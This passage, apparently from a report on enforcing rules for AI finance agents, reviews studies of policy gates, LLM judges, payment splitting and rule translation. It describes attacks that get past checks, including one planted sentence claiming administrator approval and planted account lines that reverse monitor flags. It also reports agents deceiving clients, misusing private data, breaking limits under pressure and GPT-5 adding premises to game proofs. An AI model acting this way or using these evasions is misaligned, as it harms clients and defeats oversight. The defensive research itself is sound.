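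None of the three policies is financial, and language models wrote the medical one. The sample also favours checkable rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 gave the agent no policy. Another 19 stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the terms. Only seven contained requirements precise enough to verify, and the airline and in-car policies come from those seven. The researchers call their 74% a conservative lower bound, because someone might find ways to enforce more of the requirements. That is fair for these three policies, but the share could easily be lower for a bank policy that relies on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate".

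The figure also weights every requirement equally. The 26% that software can't check could include the requirement whose breach costs the most, so a high percentage doesn't show that the most expensive breaches are covered.

Most of the requirements that fixed checks could not enforce governed the agent's tone, banned made-up information, set the order of steps in a conversation, or called for common sense. An airline rule, for example, forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Customers can ask in too many ways for code to recognise them all. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

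### Suitability, deception and privacy

Financial firms have many duties that depend on judgement. An adviser must recommend products that suit the client, describe them honestly and use the client's data only for permitted purposes. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases of this kind. The agents worked through tools in a simulated business, without a gate. They managed portfolios, quoted market prices, advised clients, set wages and priced services. The violation rate is the share of executed actions that broke the constraint under test.

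| Category | Lowest rate | Highest rate | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a numerical or legal rule | 2.7% (GLM-5) | 54.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 3.5% |
| Deception | 7.0% (GLM-5) | 28.1% (o3-mini) | 14.3% |
| Discrimination | 0.0% (GLM-5) | 57.0% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.0% |
| Privacy | 17.7% (o3-mini) | 41.7% (GLM-5) | 33.0% |

The two models with the lowest overall violation rates, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, almost always followed explicit rules and rarely discriminated, but they misused private data in at least a third of the privacy cases. If that pattern holds for newer models, better models will mostly eliminate violations that gates could have caught anyway, and leave more of those that take judgement to catch.

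These categories don't divide neatly into those a gate can check and those it can't, though. Ling and colleagues scored most kinds of violation with a fixed test on the tool call, and needed a language model for only three: leaving out required information, playing down bad news, and charging people differently because of their past behaviour. In some of the privacy cases, an adviser's agent was given a client's transaction history that it had no permission to use for the task. A bank could prevent this use by withholding the history, but people would still need to decide which data each task requires.

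Deception is harder to prevent by design. In one set of cases, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the agent must state its own product's actual record. Nobody asked for a false figure, but the eight models gave one in 31% to 71% of their actions. Software could fill in the correct return from a database, much like the fixed templates Hong and colleagues propose for some replies. But templates can't stop an agent from misleading a client with true figures in free text, for example by opening a report on a bad month with the one holding that did well.

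Six of the eight models recommended an unsuitable product in no more than 10% of actions under any kind of pressure, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never did. However, the study classifies unsuitable recommendations as rule violations and tests for them by comparing a product's risk with the client's stated tolerance, which a gate could also do. That comparison doesn't account for whether the client understood the question about risk or needs the money next year.

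The violation rates also leave out cases in which the agent took no action. In one set of advisory cases about mandatory risk warnings, GLM-5 did nothing 81% of the time and had a violation rate of zero, even though doing nothing leaves the client without the warning. A gate can hold the sale until the firm has a record of the warning, but it can't give the warning itself.

### A language model as the judge

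The usual fallback for such duties is an LLM judge. Ling and colleagues used one to score their three language-dependent violations and compared it with human reviewers on 92 decisions. With nobody trying to fool it, the judge agreed with the reviewers 89.1% of the time overall, but only 77.1% of the time on whether the agent had played down bad news, where it tended to miss violations.

Ray tested whether judges miss more attacks when the text they read includes one short sentence claiming that an administrator has already approved the request. The test used 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Of the 11 judges with complete results, eight missed more of the attackers' goals when the sentence was added, by 20 to 60 percentage points, or 7 to 21 more of the 35 goals. For the other three judges, the change could have been due to chance.

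The judges saw only the instructions, without the conversation or the tool call, and Ray tested them at a single threshold. The same sentence might not work on a judge with more context, but the attack was also very simple. Such a sentence does not affect a fixed rule that checks the firm's own records for an approval.

A company can make a judge stricter, but the judge then blocks more legitimate work. By standard statistical theory, the information available about an action sets a minimum rate of wrongful blocks for each miss rate, and no combination of judges using that information can go below it. Ray set the threshold for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, to keep misses below 10%. The judge then missed 1.0% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate tasks. With a 5% target, the method set every judge tested to block everything. This was partly because each threshold rested on only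 17 or 18 attackers' goals, too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate without blocking everything.

Even a low miss rate builds up over repeated attempts. If a judge misses a share β of bad actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of H bad actions gets through is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If the rules miss 1% of unsafe attempts, and each miss is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 39%. Real misses aren't independent, and a company may cut off an agent after a few refusals. But an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

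Some judges can take into account where an instruction came from, which this test doesn't measure. Ray also gave judges 123 pairs in which the tool call was the same, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from text the agent had read in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the second, unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did barely better than guessing. A gate that records where instructions come from can get the same information without a judge. No such record shows whether a sales pitch is misleading, so the firm must rely on a judge or a human reviewer for that.

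### Harms the rules allowed in tests

Some harms get through even though a fixed rule could have caught them. For example, NOMOS allowed some injected payments because the agent diverted them to a payee already in the account's history. Yu and colleagues saw this in 8 of 288 attacked runs, and in 11 of 140 with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent.

The benchmark counted these runs as failed attacks because the attacker got nothing, but the account holder still lost money, or at least had to ask for it back. The gap would be more serious if the attacker were a known payee. A dishonest supplier could plant an instruction in its own invoice asking for a second payment, which would pass the payee check because the company had paid that supplier before. A rule that matches each payment to one unpaid invoice would catch the duplicate, but none of the three rules in the test did this.

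Yu and colleagues found that AgentDojo's nine banking attacks reduce to three questions about a tool call, and that seven of the nine depend on whether the user named the target. Three rules were enough because the attackers' goals were so alike. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether those rules would stop an inflated invoice or an early payment.

Rules written for one kind of work can also miss harmful actions in another. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested fired on nearly every successful banking attack but on only 16.5% of successful travel attacks, because few of the travel attacks moved money or exported data.

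Some attacks, such as the hotel recommendations that got past FORGE, need no tool call. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the attacks that got past NOMOS outside banking to goals that can be met this way. In finance, an attacker could get an agent to tell a customer to move savings into a fraudulent fund. The customer would make the transfer using their own login, so it would never pass through the agent's gate. A company could add a check on the agent's replies, but it would need a judge to decide whether a recommendation is honest.

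### Twelve payments of $9,000

Payment splitting is a well-known gap that can be hard to close. Suppose a company limits each payment to $10,000, and an agent makes twelve payments of $9,000 in one day. Each payment is under the limit, so the rule allows all $108,000 to leave the account.

The obvious remedy is a daily total for each payee. Ray gives this rule as an example of one that a gate can enforce exactly. The gate keeps a counter for each payee and day, and allows a payment only if:

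spent today on this payee + new amount ≤ cap

If an agent tries to send twelve $9,000 payments to one payee, a gate with a $10,000 cap per payee allows the first and blocks the other eleven, because each would bring the total to $18,000. But if the agent sends the payments to twelve different payees, all twelve pass, because each payee's total reaches only $9,000. The company can add a limit on the day's total across all payees, say $50,000.

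| Rules in force | How the agent splits the money | Payments that pass | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment | Any | 12 | $108,000 |
| Also $10,000 a day per payee | One payee | 1 | $9,000 |
| Also $10,000 a day per payee | Twelve payees | 12 | $108,000 |
| Also $50,000 a day in total | Twelve payees | 5 | $45,000 |

An agent that pays one payee $9,000 a day for twelve days would pass all three rules. The counters also reset at midnight, so an agent could pay the same payee $9,000 just before and $9,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total fixes the midnight problem, and a monthly cap limits slow splitting, but each new limit also blocks legitimate payments, just as the $50,000 limit would block most companies' payroll.

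Adding an approved-payee list makes splitting much harder for an outsider, who would need twelve accounts on the list. It doesn't stop an agent from splitting payments among real suppliers to get round a limit. Experiments by Ling and colleagues suggest that agents under pressure break limits even without an attacker. They ran portfolio agents for 30 simulated periods and raised the performance target every ten periods. All eight models respected the position limit in the first ten. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, while agents with an unchanged target never broke the limit. The study had no gate to block violations, so it doesn't show whether an agent facing a hard limit would start splitting its trades.

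Unlike more specific rules, a limit on total payments limits losses from errors that its author didn't foresee. Whether the agent pays a fraudster, duplicates an invoice or misreads an amount, the payments that the gate counts can't exceed $50,000 a day. The limit doesn't protect against harms that aren't payments, such as when an agent accepts a bad contract or fails to sell a falling share.

### Can a company list the gaps and close them?

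One reply is that a payment agent does a narrow job. Hong and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed set of tasks and tools can take only a limited range of actions, so engineers can write down the requirements in advance. They note that all five benchmarks with checkable rules for the whole agent concern such narrow agents. Rules are much easier to write for an agent that can only read invoices, look up suppliers and propose payments than for one with a web browser and a command line.

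Their own attempt shows how large the list can get. To build the medical policy, they used an automated version of a standard engineering method that works backwards from possible accidents to the requirements that would prevent them. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements for one records assistant. Many were probably near-duplicates, but the researchers examined only a random 4%, and no medical expert reviewed the result. A bank could do better with its own staff and records of past fraud, but it still wouldn't know when the list was complete, because the list would omit any harm that nobody had imagined.

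Adding a rule after each incident also helps because it stops the same thing from happening again, and most gaps will probably close this way. But the company still bears the first loss, and a single payment can be large enough for that loss to matter.

Another remedy is to deny by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If a software update gives the agent a new tool for opening a credit line, the gate blocks the tool until someone writes a rule permitting it. In one small test, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a FORGE policy as a list of permitted file reads and emails, based on security clearances. In five trials at each of two clearance levels, the policy stopped every attempt to leak secret files and let the agent complete every legitimate task. The agent had only two tools and a simple job, so this was an easy case for the approach.

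A gate that denies by default blocks every kind of action the rules don't permit, but it can still allow unsafe actions of a kind they do permit. For example, if a rule allows payments to approved suppliers, the gate will also allow a duplicate payment to an approved supplier. Preventing this requires a narrower rule, so the rule's author again has to foresee the harm.

The drawback is that the gate blocks anything new until a person deals with it, including a first invoice from a new contractor, a refund in an unusual currency or a tax payment to an office that has changed its account. For most payments, this means a delay of a few hours. In trading, the delay alone can cause a loss, because the unlisted order may be the one that would have closed the position. A firm can limit the harm by setting a separate default for each kind of action. For example, it could deny unlisted payments but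 allow unlisted trades that only reduce an existing holding.

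## What happens when a rule is written or translated wrongly?

Even if a company has a rule for every harm it can think of, one of those rules may not mean what its author intended. The gate then enforces the mistaken rule as consistently as it would a correct one, so it blocks the same legitimate work or allows the same bad action every time.

### One sentence, three capital limits

The Lean-Agent Protocol requires a proof of compliance for each trade. Rashie gives this example of a policy: "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." The policy is ambiguous despite its exact percentage. "Daily" suggests a figure fixed each morning, but "available" suggests whatever the firm hasn't yet committed, and "trades" could mean each trade or the day's trades combined.

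Suppose a firm starts the day with $100 million in capital (C) and has committed $60 million of it (S) by noon, when its agent proposes an $8 million trade (t).

| Reading | Formula | Largest trade allowed now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trade is at most 10% of opening capital | t ≤ 0.1C | $10 million | Allow |
| Each trade is at most 10% of what remains | t ≤ 0.1(C − S) | $4 million | Block |
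| The day's trades together are at most 10% of opening capital | S + t ≤ 0.1C | None | Block |

Under the limit on the day's total, the firm would have had to stop at $10 million instead of reaching $60 million.

The firm can't use Lean to determine which formula matches the rule it intended, because the proofs that 8 is at most 10 and that 8 is more than 4 are both valid. An engineer could also write a gate for each formula and prove that its code applies that formula correctly in every case. The firm would then have three verified gates that don't all give the same result for the same trade.

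The formulas can at least be ranked by strictness. If S + t ≤ 0.1C, then t ≤ 0.1C − S, which is no more than 0.1C − 0.1S. So the limit on remaining capital allows every trade that the limit on the day's total allows, and the limit on opening capital allows every trade that the limit on remaining capital allows. A firm unsure which formula is right could enforce the strictest one until someone decides, but its traders would have to stop after $10 million. The limit on remaining capital is much looser over a whole day than it looks at noon, since ten consecutive trades at the maximum size would commit about $65 million.

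Reviewing the Lean code alone may not reveal which choice was made. Suppose the code compares the trade with 10% of a variable called "capital". The same code limits each trade to 10% of opening capital if the surrounding software sets that variable to the morning's figure, or to 10% of what remains if the software uses the current balance.

Rashie argues that Aristotle, the system that translates policies into Lean, can use Lean's error messages to correct its own mistakes. In Rashie's mathematical example, Aristotle confused strictly decreasing sequences with weakly decreasing ones, and Lean rejected the result. This works when there is a fixed statement to prove and the mistake makes the proof fail. But a trading limit is a definition, and all three definitions compile, so Lean produces no error message for Aristotle to use.

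The paper proposes a fixed table that links phrases to Lean symbols, to stop attackers from manipulating the translation. "Available daily capital" would then always become the same symbol, but someone would still have to decide what figure that symbol stands for.

### How often model-written rules are defective

Yu and colleagues counted the defects in rules that a language model had extracted for their gate, NOMOS. The model read each policy document five times and proposed rules. An ordinary program then checked them for structural defects, which are faults that stop a rule from working properly whatever the policy says.

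| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs something that no available tool can supply | 5 | 0 |
| Requires the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

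These percentages include repeated mistakes, because the model could make the same one on several readings. After the program repaired or rejected the defective candidates and merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

The four retail candidates in the last defect row would have caused a deadlock. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups needed for authentication. A person would assume the lookups were exempt, but a gate enforces only what the rule contains. The program fixed the rule by removing the two lookups from its list of guarded tools.

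It checks each rule separately, though, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules that block each other's tools, and the gate loaded both without reporting a problem. In a payments department, one rule might require a manager's approval before the agent opens a supplier's record, while another requires the agent to open the record before asking for approval.

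A repeat of the extraction with all the checks switched off produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not work, and five retail rules, three of which could not work. With the checks on, no such rules remained. This is limited evidence for the checks, because the test for whether a rule could work covered the same faults that the checks remove. It also doesn't show that the surviving rules mean the right thing.

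A stronger model made fewer kinds of mistake but still made some. Six of the frontier model's 91 candidate rules for the airline system read an argument that the tool didn't have. The model also wrote a rule requiring authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the system has no tool for authenticating anyone. That rule would have made the gate refuse every call, but a check removed it when the gate loaded the file.

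### Errors that block and errors that admit

A deadlock is disruptive but easy to notice, because nobody can get any work done. Errors that let bad actions through are harder to find, because a faulty rule that never fires looks the same as a working rule that nobody has broken.

In the customer-service version of NOMOS, a missing argument makes a rule block the tool permanently, but in the AgentDojo version it stops a prohibition from ever firing. When Yu and colleagues compiled rules for AgentDojo's office tasks without checking for this, five of the six links between the unknown-recipient rules and their tools were inactive. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with the gate running and 7.3% without it.

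On the workplace-chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded, all through a rule that could never trigger. Repairing the rule stopped all 15, but the repair replaced the inactive condition with a broader one, and the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. A company that discovers such a rule after months of use may find that the working version blocks tasks its staff rely on.

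A rule can also work as written and still allow actions that the policy forbids. The travel policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event. The compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user had asked for an email, so the gate allowed an attacker's calendar event. Another run of the same model on the same policy had produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the event, so the outcome depended on which run the researchers kept.

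Some mistakes make a rule block legitimate actions and also allow prohibited ones. A phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. When Yu and colleagues applied the rule to recorded runs that the agent had completed successfully, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. It would also have allowed a request to a customer who owed nothing, which the policy was meant to prevent.

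### Translating policies into logic

NOMOS limits the damage a model can do because the model can only choose from a short list of conditions. Other researchers have let models write in a full formal language, which leaves more room for error.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policy into Cedar, an access-control language. Software rejected rules that had invalid syntax or unknown fields, conflicted with other rules, or could never apply. Another model then judged whether the rules matched the text. The policy was for a medical-records assistant and came from tests by Hong and colleagues. The researchers applied the finished rules to recorded runs.

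Depending on the agent's tools, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks in the earlier study. They may be right, but a rule set that blocked every change would have scored 100%. The tasks were harmless ones that a clinic might give its agent every day. Even with the hand-written checks in force, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that included an attempted change. The study measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its work, so it can't distinguish refusals the policy requires from those caused by a bad translation.

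One of the published rules is meant to stop the agent from searching clinical records without identifying a patient, but it only blocks calls whose arguments contain a patient field set to "null". A call that left the field out wouldn't match, so the policy would allow it unless another rule forbade it. A companion rule for changing records is safer because it blocks any call without a patient reference. This difference in wording may never have mattered in the recorded runs, but both rules had passed all the syntax and conflict checks.

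*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a way to look for mistranslations when there is no correct version to compare against. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English without seeing the original, then translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can be true, checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

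Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. On the first attempt, the two versions agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After a model identified the faulty step and redid it, agreement rose to between 78.9% and 94.7%.

Agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation. Rules that still failed after this repair were about 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to have drifted from the original meaning as rules that passed. But about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted too. These figures are rough because a small language model compared the meanings, and it is not very reliable on legal text.

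The method can't catch an error that is repeated in every translation. If the model takes "available daily capital" to mean opening capital, the English version will read something like "no trade may exceed 10% of opening capital". Because that sentence is clear, the model translates it back into the same formula and the solver reports a match. The round trip is probably most useful here for producing an English version in which a compliance officer might notice the word "opening".

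Several of the rules that were still wrong after attempted repair resemble financial ones. Some had exceptions, which the model tended to reverse. Others had a threshold that depended on another fact, and the model often dropped the dependency. A rule that requires approval above £5,000, or above £10,000 for suppliers under contract, has this form. The researchers also translated each rule in isolation, so the model couldn't use definitions from elsewhere in the document. A trading policy might well define "available daily capital" in an appendix.

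A model might also change the premises to make a proof succeed. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean and prove or disprove a conclusion. When they did both steps in one pass, 87% to 99% of their output compiled, and the researchers found no systematic rigging. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

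The results were worse when the model had to commit to its premises before starting the proof. In 107 of 909 such runs, GPT-5 added a premise during the proof. Of the 105 additions the researchers classified, 59 asserted the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but when it went wrong, it had usually mistranslated a premise at the start, so the later proof was consistent with the error. In one single-pass run, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and an LLM judge missed the change.

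The danger of GPT-5's behaviour for a trading gate is that a proof could assume the trade is within the limit. The gate can prevent this by fixing the rules and facts in advance and rejecting any proof that adds to them. Kim and colleagues detected the extra premises by comparing the two versions, but such a comparison would not reveal a premise that was wrong from the start.

### Which checks find which errors

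The table shows how the available checks would handle four of the errors described above. The entries are inferences from how each check works, because nobody has tested all the checks on the same set of faulty rules.

| Check | Authentication deadlock | Reversed payment-request rule | Rule that reads a missing argument | Wrong reading of the capital limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-checking | No | No | Yes, if each tool's arguments have declared types | No |
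| NOMOS's structural checks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Solver check for conflicting or empty rules | Only if the model of the system includes which tools authenticate | No | Only if the model of the system includes each tool's arguments | No |
| Round-trip translation | No | No, if the reversal survives the trip | No | No |
| Replay over successful past runs | Yes | Yes | Not if the rule never fires | Only if it blocks past trades |
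| A person deciding test cases | Yes, given a suitable case | Yes, given a suitable case | Yes, given a suitable case | Yes, given a suitable case |

Type-checking and the structural checks take almost no computing time, and the defect counts show that they are necessary. A solver can also find rules that contradict each other, such as one that requires payees to be on a list and another that forbids payments to anyone on it, and rules with impossible conditions, such as an amount both above £5,000 and below £1,000. All three capital limits would pass, because each is consistent and blocks some trades.

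Yu and colleagues found the reversed payment-request rule, which had passed every structural check, by replaying runs that an agent had completed successfully without a gate. They counted how often each rule would have refused calls to each tool, and flagged a rule for repair if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. The same condition refused none of 44 calls to a tool for restoring phone lines, so the test also showed that the condition was wrong only for payment requests.

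Still, replay caught only one faulty rule, and the researchers chose the 90% threshold knowing about that rule. No airline or retail rule reached the threshold, even though the airline rules contained a known mistake that blocked some cabin upgrades the policy allowed. A rule that is wrong in a minority of cases can stay well below the threshold. Replay also needs examples, and one airline tool had none because the agent had never called it in a successful run.

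Suppose the trading firm replayed its capital rule over a past day with 20 trades of $2 million each, all of which its compliance staff had considered acceptable. The limit on the day's total would block the last 15 trades, or 75%. That is below the 90% threshold, but anyone who looked at the blocked trades would see that the rule was wrong for this firm. The other two limits would allow all 20 trades, so the firm couldn't use this day's record to choose between them. The firm would need a day on which traders had placed large orders late, or a record of orders that staff had rejected.

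Replaying known violations would help find rules that are too weak. If a rule about unknown payees fires on none of the company's past frauds that involved new accounts, someone should check whether it can fire at all. Most companies will have few such cases, but they can write more by hand.

Only human review can settle what the policy was supposed to mean, but reading the rules isn't always enough. The mistake about cabin upgrades also appeared in the rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand to check their gate. Because both sets of rules shared this misreading, the hand-written set also called for all 228 airline refusals that the compiled rules made in a replay, including the wrong ones.

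Reviewing individual decisions exposed faults that Yu and colleagues had missed when writing their rules. They had a language model give a second opinion on 160 calls that the hand-written rules had classified, and it disagreed on 77. Thirty of these disagreements came from the model's errors about recorded facts, 43 were differences of interpretation, and one remained unresolved. Only the other three revealed real gaps, in two retail rules. After the researchers filled the gaps, the measured violation rate for the gated retail agent rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

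A more efficient approach is to show people only the cases where two plausible readings disagree. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents a tool called Monty that does this for statements about Java programs. One statement says that after a program inserts an element into a list at a valid position, that position will hold the element. Two formal versions of this statement differ only when the inserted element is "null", so Monty shows the user that case and keeps the version that matches the user's answer.

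With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of examples. Some of that gain came from automatic filtering before any question reached the user. The user was a software simulation with access to the right answer, so the result doesn't show how well busy compliance staff would do.

This method suits the capital limit well. A solver can search for values on which two formulas give different decisions, and the compliance officer can say which decision is right without reading Lean. For example, the officer could be asked whether the firm should allow an $8 million trade after committing $60 million of its $100 million. If the officer says yes, only the limit on opening capital fits. If the officer says no, the next question is whether the firm should allow a $5 million trade after committing $20 million.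 The limit on remaining capital allows it, because 10% of $80 million is $8 million, but the limit on the day's total blocks it. These two answers are enough to choose among the three formulas, though the officer may also realise that none of them is the rule the firm wants.

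## What happens when the gate works from false or outdated facts?

Even a correctly written rule can give the wrong result if the gate applies it to a wrong fact.

Suppose a company requires its bank balance to stay above £10,000, and an agent proposes a £20,000 payment. The gate reads a balance of £50,000, calculates that £30,000 would remain, and allows the payment. But that balance was recorded at nine o'clock, and the company has since paid £35,000 in wages. The true balance is £15,000, so the payment overdraws the account by £5,000.

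A wrong price can defeat a trading limit in the same way. Many British share prices are quoted in pence. If a share costs £40 and a data feed delivers "40" to software that reads prices in pence, the gate values an order for 100,000 shares at £40,000 instead of £4 million, and the order passes a £100,000 limit. The opposite mistake would overvalue every order a hundredfold, and the gate would block legitimate trades.

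A company can catch the old balance by recording when each fact arrived and refusing to use one older than, say, a minute. That wouldn't catch the bad price, which is recent but wrong. It also wouldn't help if an attacker can write to the records the gate uses.

### Planted account data

Kekatos and colleagues tested whether planted text could make an attacker's account look like a known payee. Their payment rule, which flags transfers to payees absent from earlier account data, had flagged 403 successful attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They added one line naming the attacker's account to the recorded text of each flagged run and reapplied the rule. When the monitor wrongly read the line as account data, the attacker counted as a known payee, which reversed 94.0% of the flags.

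A similar rule for email recipients lost 99.0% of its 203 flags, even though it accepted addresses only from tool results. That restriction didn't help because planted text often reaches an agent inside a tool result, such as the contents of an email.

The researchers then changed the rules to accept a payee or recipient only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. After this change, none of the planted lines reversed a flag. In this test, the payment rule still flagged as many attacks as before and no more legitimate runs.

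Without the planted lines, the weak and strong versions gave identical results. A company that tested both on its past payments would therefore see no difference and might choose the weak one because it is simpler to build. To reveal the difference, the test has to include someone trying to corrupt the gate's records.

The zero result covers only one family of attacks. The researchers added these attacks to old recordings, so no attacker could adapt to the stronger rule. The researchers note that the rule would not stop someone who can forge a lookup or who controls the system that answers it.

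Accurate account data can also mislead. The payment rule counts past senders as known payees, so a stranger who had once sent the company a small sum would qualify. It would be safer to count only accounts that the company has verified or chosen to pay before. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, including that a payee must have been known before the current session and that an approval must name the exact payee and amount. They couldn't test these because the recordings don't contain the necessary information.

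### Changes between the check and the payment

A fact can be true when the gate checks it and false when the payment runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. For example, the gate might confirm at 10:00 that Hallam Paper is an approved supplier. The fraud team suspends the supplier at 10:01, and the payment leaves at 10:02.

A gate that cancelled the payment whenever the supplier's record had changed would also cancel it after a harmless edit, such as a clerk correcting Hallam Paper's phone number.

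Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different guards distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They used 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting someone access, but no payments. For each operation, they created changes that made it unsafe and matching changes that didn't. A script proposed the correct operation, and another program changed the database just before the operation took effect.

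With no guard, 45.5% of the 3,520 scripted decisions had an unsafe result. When the researchers replayed 3,456 proposals from three small language models, the figure was 39.3%. Both percentages depend on the mix of changes that the researchers chose, so they don't show how often a changed record would make a real payment unsafe. The comparison between guards is more useful:

| Guard | When it blocks | Unsafe results in the 3,520 decisions | Harmless changes blocked |
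|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Anything in the monitored state has changed | 0 | 100% |
| Version | The record the agent read has changed | 0 | 80% |
| Condition | A stated condition for the operation no longer holds | 0 | 0% |

For Hallam Paper, a condition guard would check at the moment of payment that the supplier is still approved and its account number hasn't changed. A new phone number wouldn't affect the check.

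The condition guard can catch only the hazards that its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the list didn't cover, including an expired approval and an exhausted quota. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The global and version guards stopped the three that changed the record itself, but missed the two that changed other tables. For its largest payments, a company might prefer a version guard, accepting more unnecessary refusals in order to catch some problems that nobody thought to list.

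The timing of the check also matters. One guard read the record, checked it, and then wrote its update as a separate step. When the researchers forced the record to change between the check and the write, the guard did no better than no guard. In a second experiment, where changes arrived at random times, the same guard had unsafe results in at most 0.2% of attempts, while unguarded writes reached 66.0% in one busy setting. A separate check just before payment therefore removes most of the risk from accidental changes, but someone who can time the change could still defeat it.

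The gap is harder to close when approval and payment are in different systems, as they often are when a company pays through a bank. In the forced tests, 9.1% of decisions were unsafe when a guard checked authorisation in one system and then acted in another. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system making the change should validate the authorisation itself.

They also looked at what four small models do after a block, when a harmful change has made any retry unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the notice reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. That fell to 1.6% when the notice named the failed condition and gave the current value. A specific error message reduces unsafe retries, but the guard still has to stop those that remain.

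### Two payments from one budget

A payment can also become unsafe because another legitimate payment got there first. Suppose a department has a budget of $100,000 and has spent $60,000. Two agents each propose a $30,000 payment, and the gate applies this rule:

spent + new payment ≤ budget

For each agent, the gate calculates $60,000 + $30,000 = $90,000 and allows the payment. Each check is correct for the figure it uses, but if the gate makes both checks before recording either payment, both payments go through and the total reaches $120,000.

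The payments may come from different bank accounts and go to different suppliers. Software that looks only for conflicting changes to an account would miss this conflict because it is over the department's total.

The gate can prevent this by serialising the payments, which means finishing one before checking the next. It checks the first payment, makes it, and records a new total of $90,000. The second check then gives $90,000 + $30,000 = $120,000, so the gate blocks the second payment.

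Alternatively, the gate can reserve the money when it approves a payment. The rule becomes:

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ budget

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Gate approves the first payment | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Gate refuses the second payment | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| First payment completes | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

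The gate must check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the check before either reservation appears.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested both methods in a prototype called MasuGate. In one experiment, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. Without coordination, about 80 went through. Using Cedar made no difference, because it received the spending figure with each request and didn't control what happened to the budget afterwards. With serialised checks or reservations, exactly 50 went through.

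Payments need to wait for each other only when they draw on the same budget. With 10 milliseconds of protected work per transfer, MasuGate completed 86.4 transfers a second this way, compared with 52.7 when every transfer waited in a single queue. Few accounts departments make even 50 payments a second, so the simpler single queue may be fast enough for them.

Human approval makes the choice more important because a manager may take hours to decide. If the gate holds up every other payment until then, the department can't work. If it lets other payments proceed and rechecks the budget after the manager approves, it won't overspend, but the money for the approved payment may already be gone. In Peng and Wu's test of many teams, competing transfers used up the money for every approved payment that relied on a second check. Reserving the money in advance preserved every approval while letting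 other teams' transfers continue, although progress was slow when many teams were active.

Reserving money for a pending request also prevents others from using it. If the manager takes three days to reject an agent's $30,000 request, that money is unavailable for those three days. A faulty agent could reserve the whole budget without spending any of it. A company would probably want to make reservations expire and limit how much each agent can reserve.

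A gate that reliably enforces one limit can still let agents break others. Peng and Wu also ran a scripted purchasing simulation with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a spending guard that checks and charges each user's daily limit in one step. No user exceeded that limit, but of the 71.6 purchases completed in an average run, 12.6 relied on outdated information, and purchases broke team budgets and stock limits. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6 purchases, all valid. Peng and Wu designed both MasuGate and the simulation, which had many purchases competing for the same resources, so the difference may not be as large in a real company.

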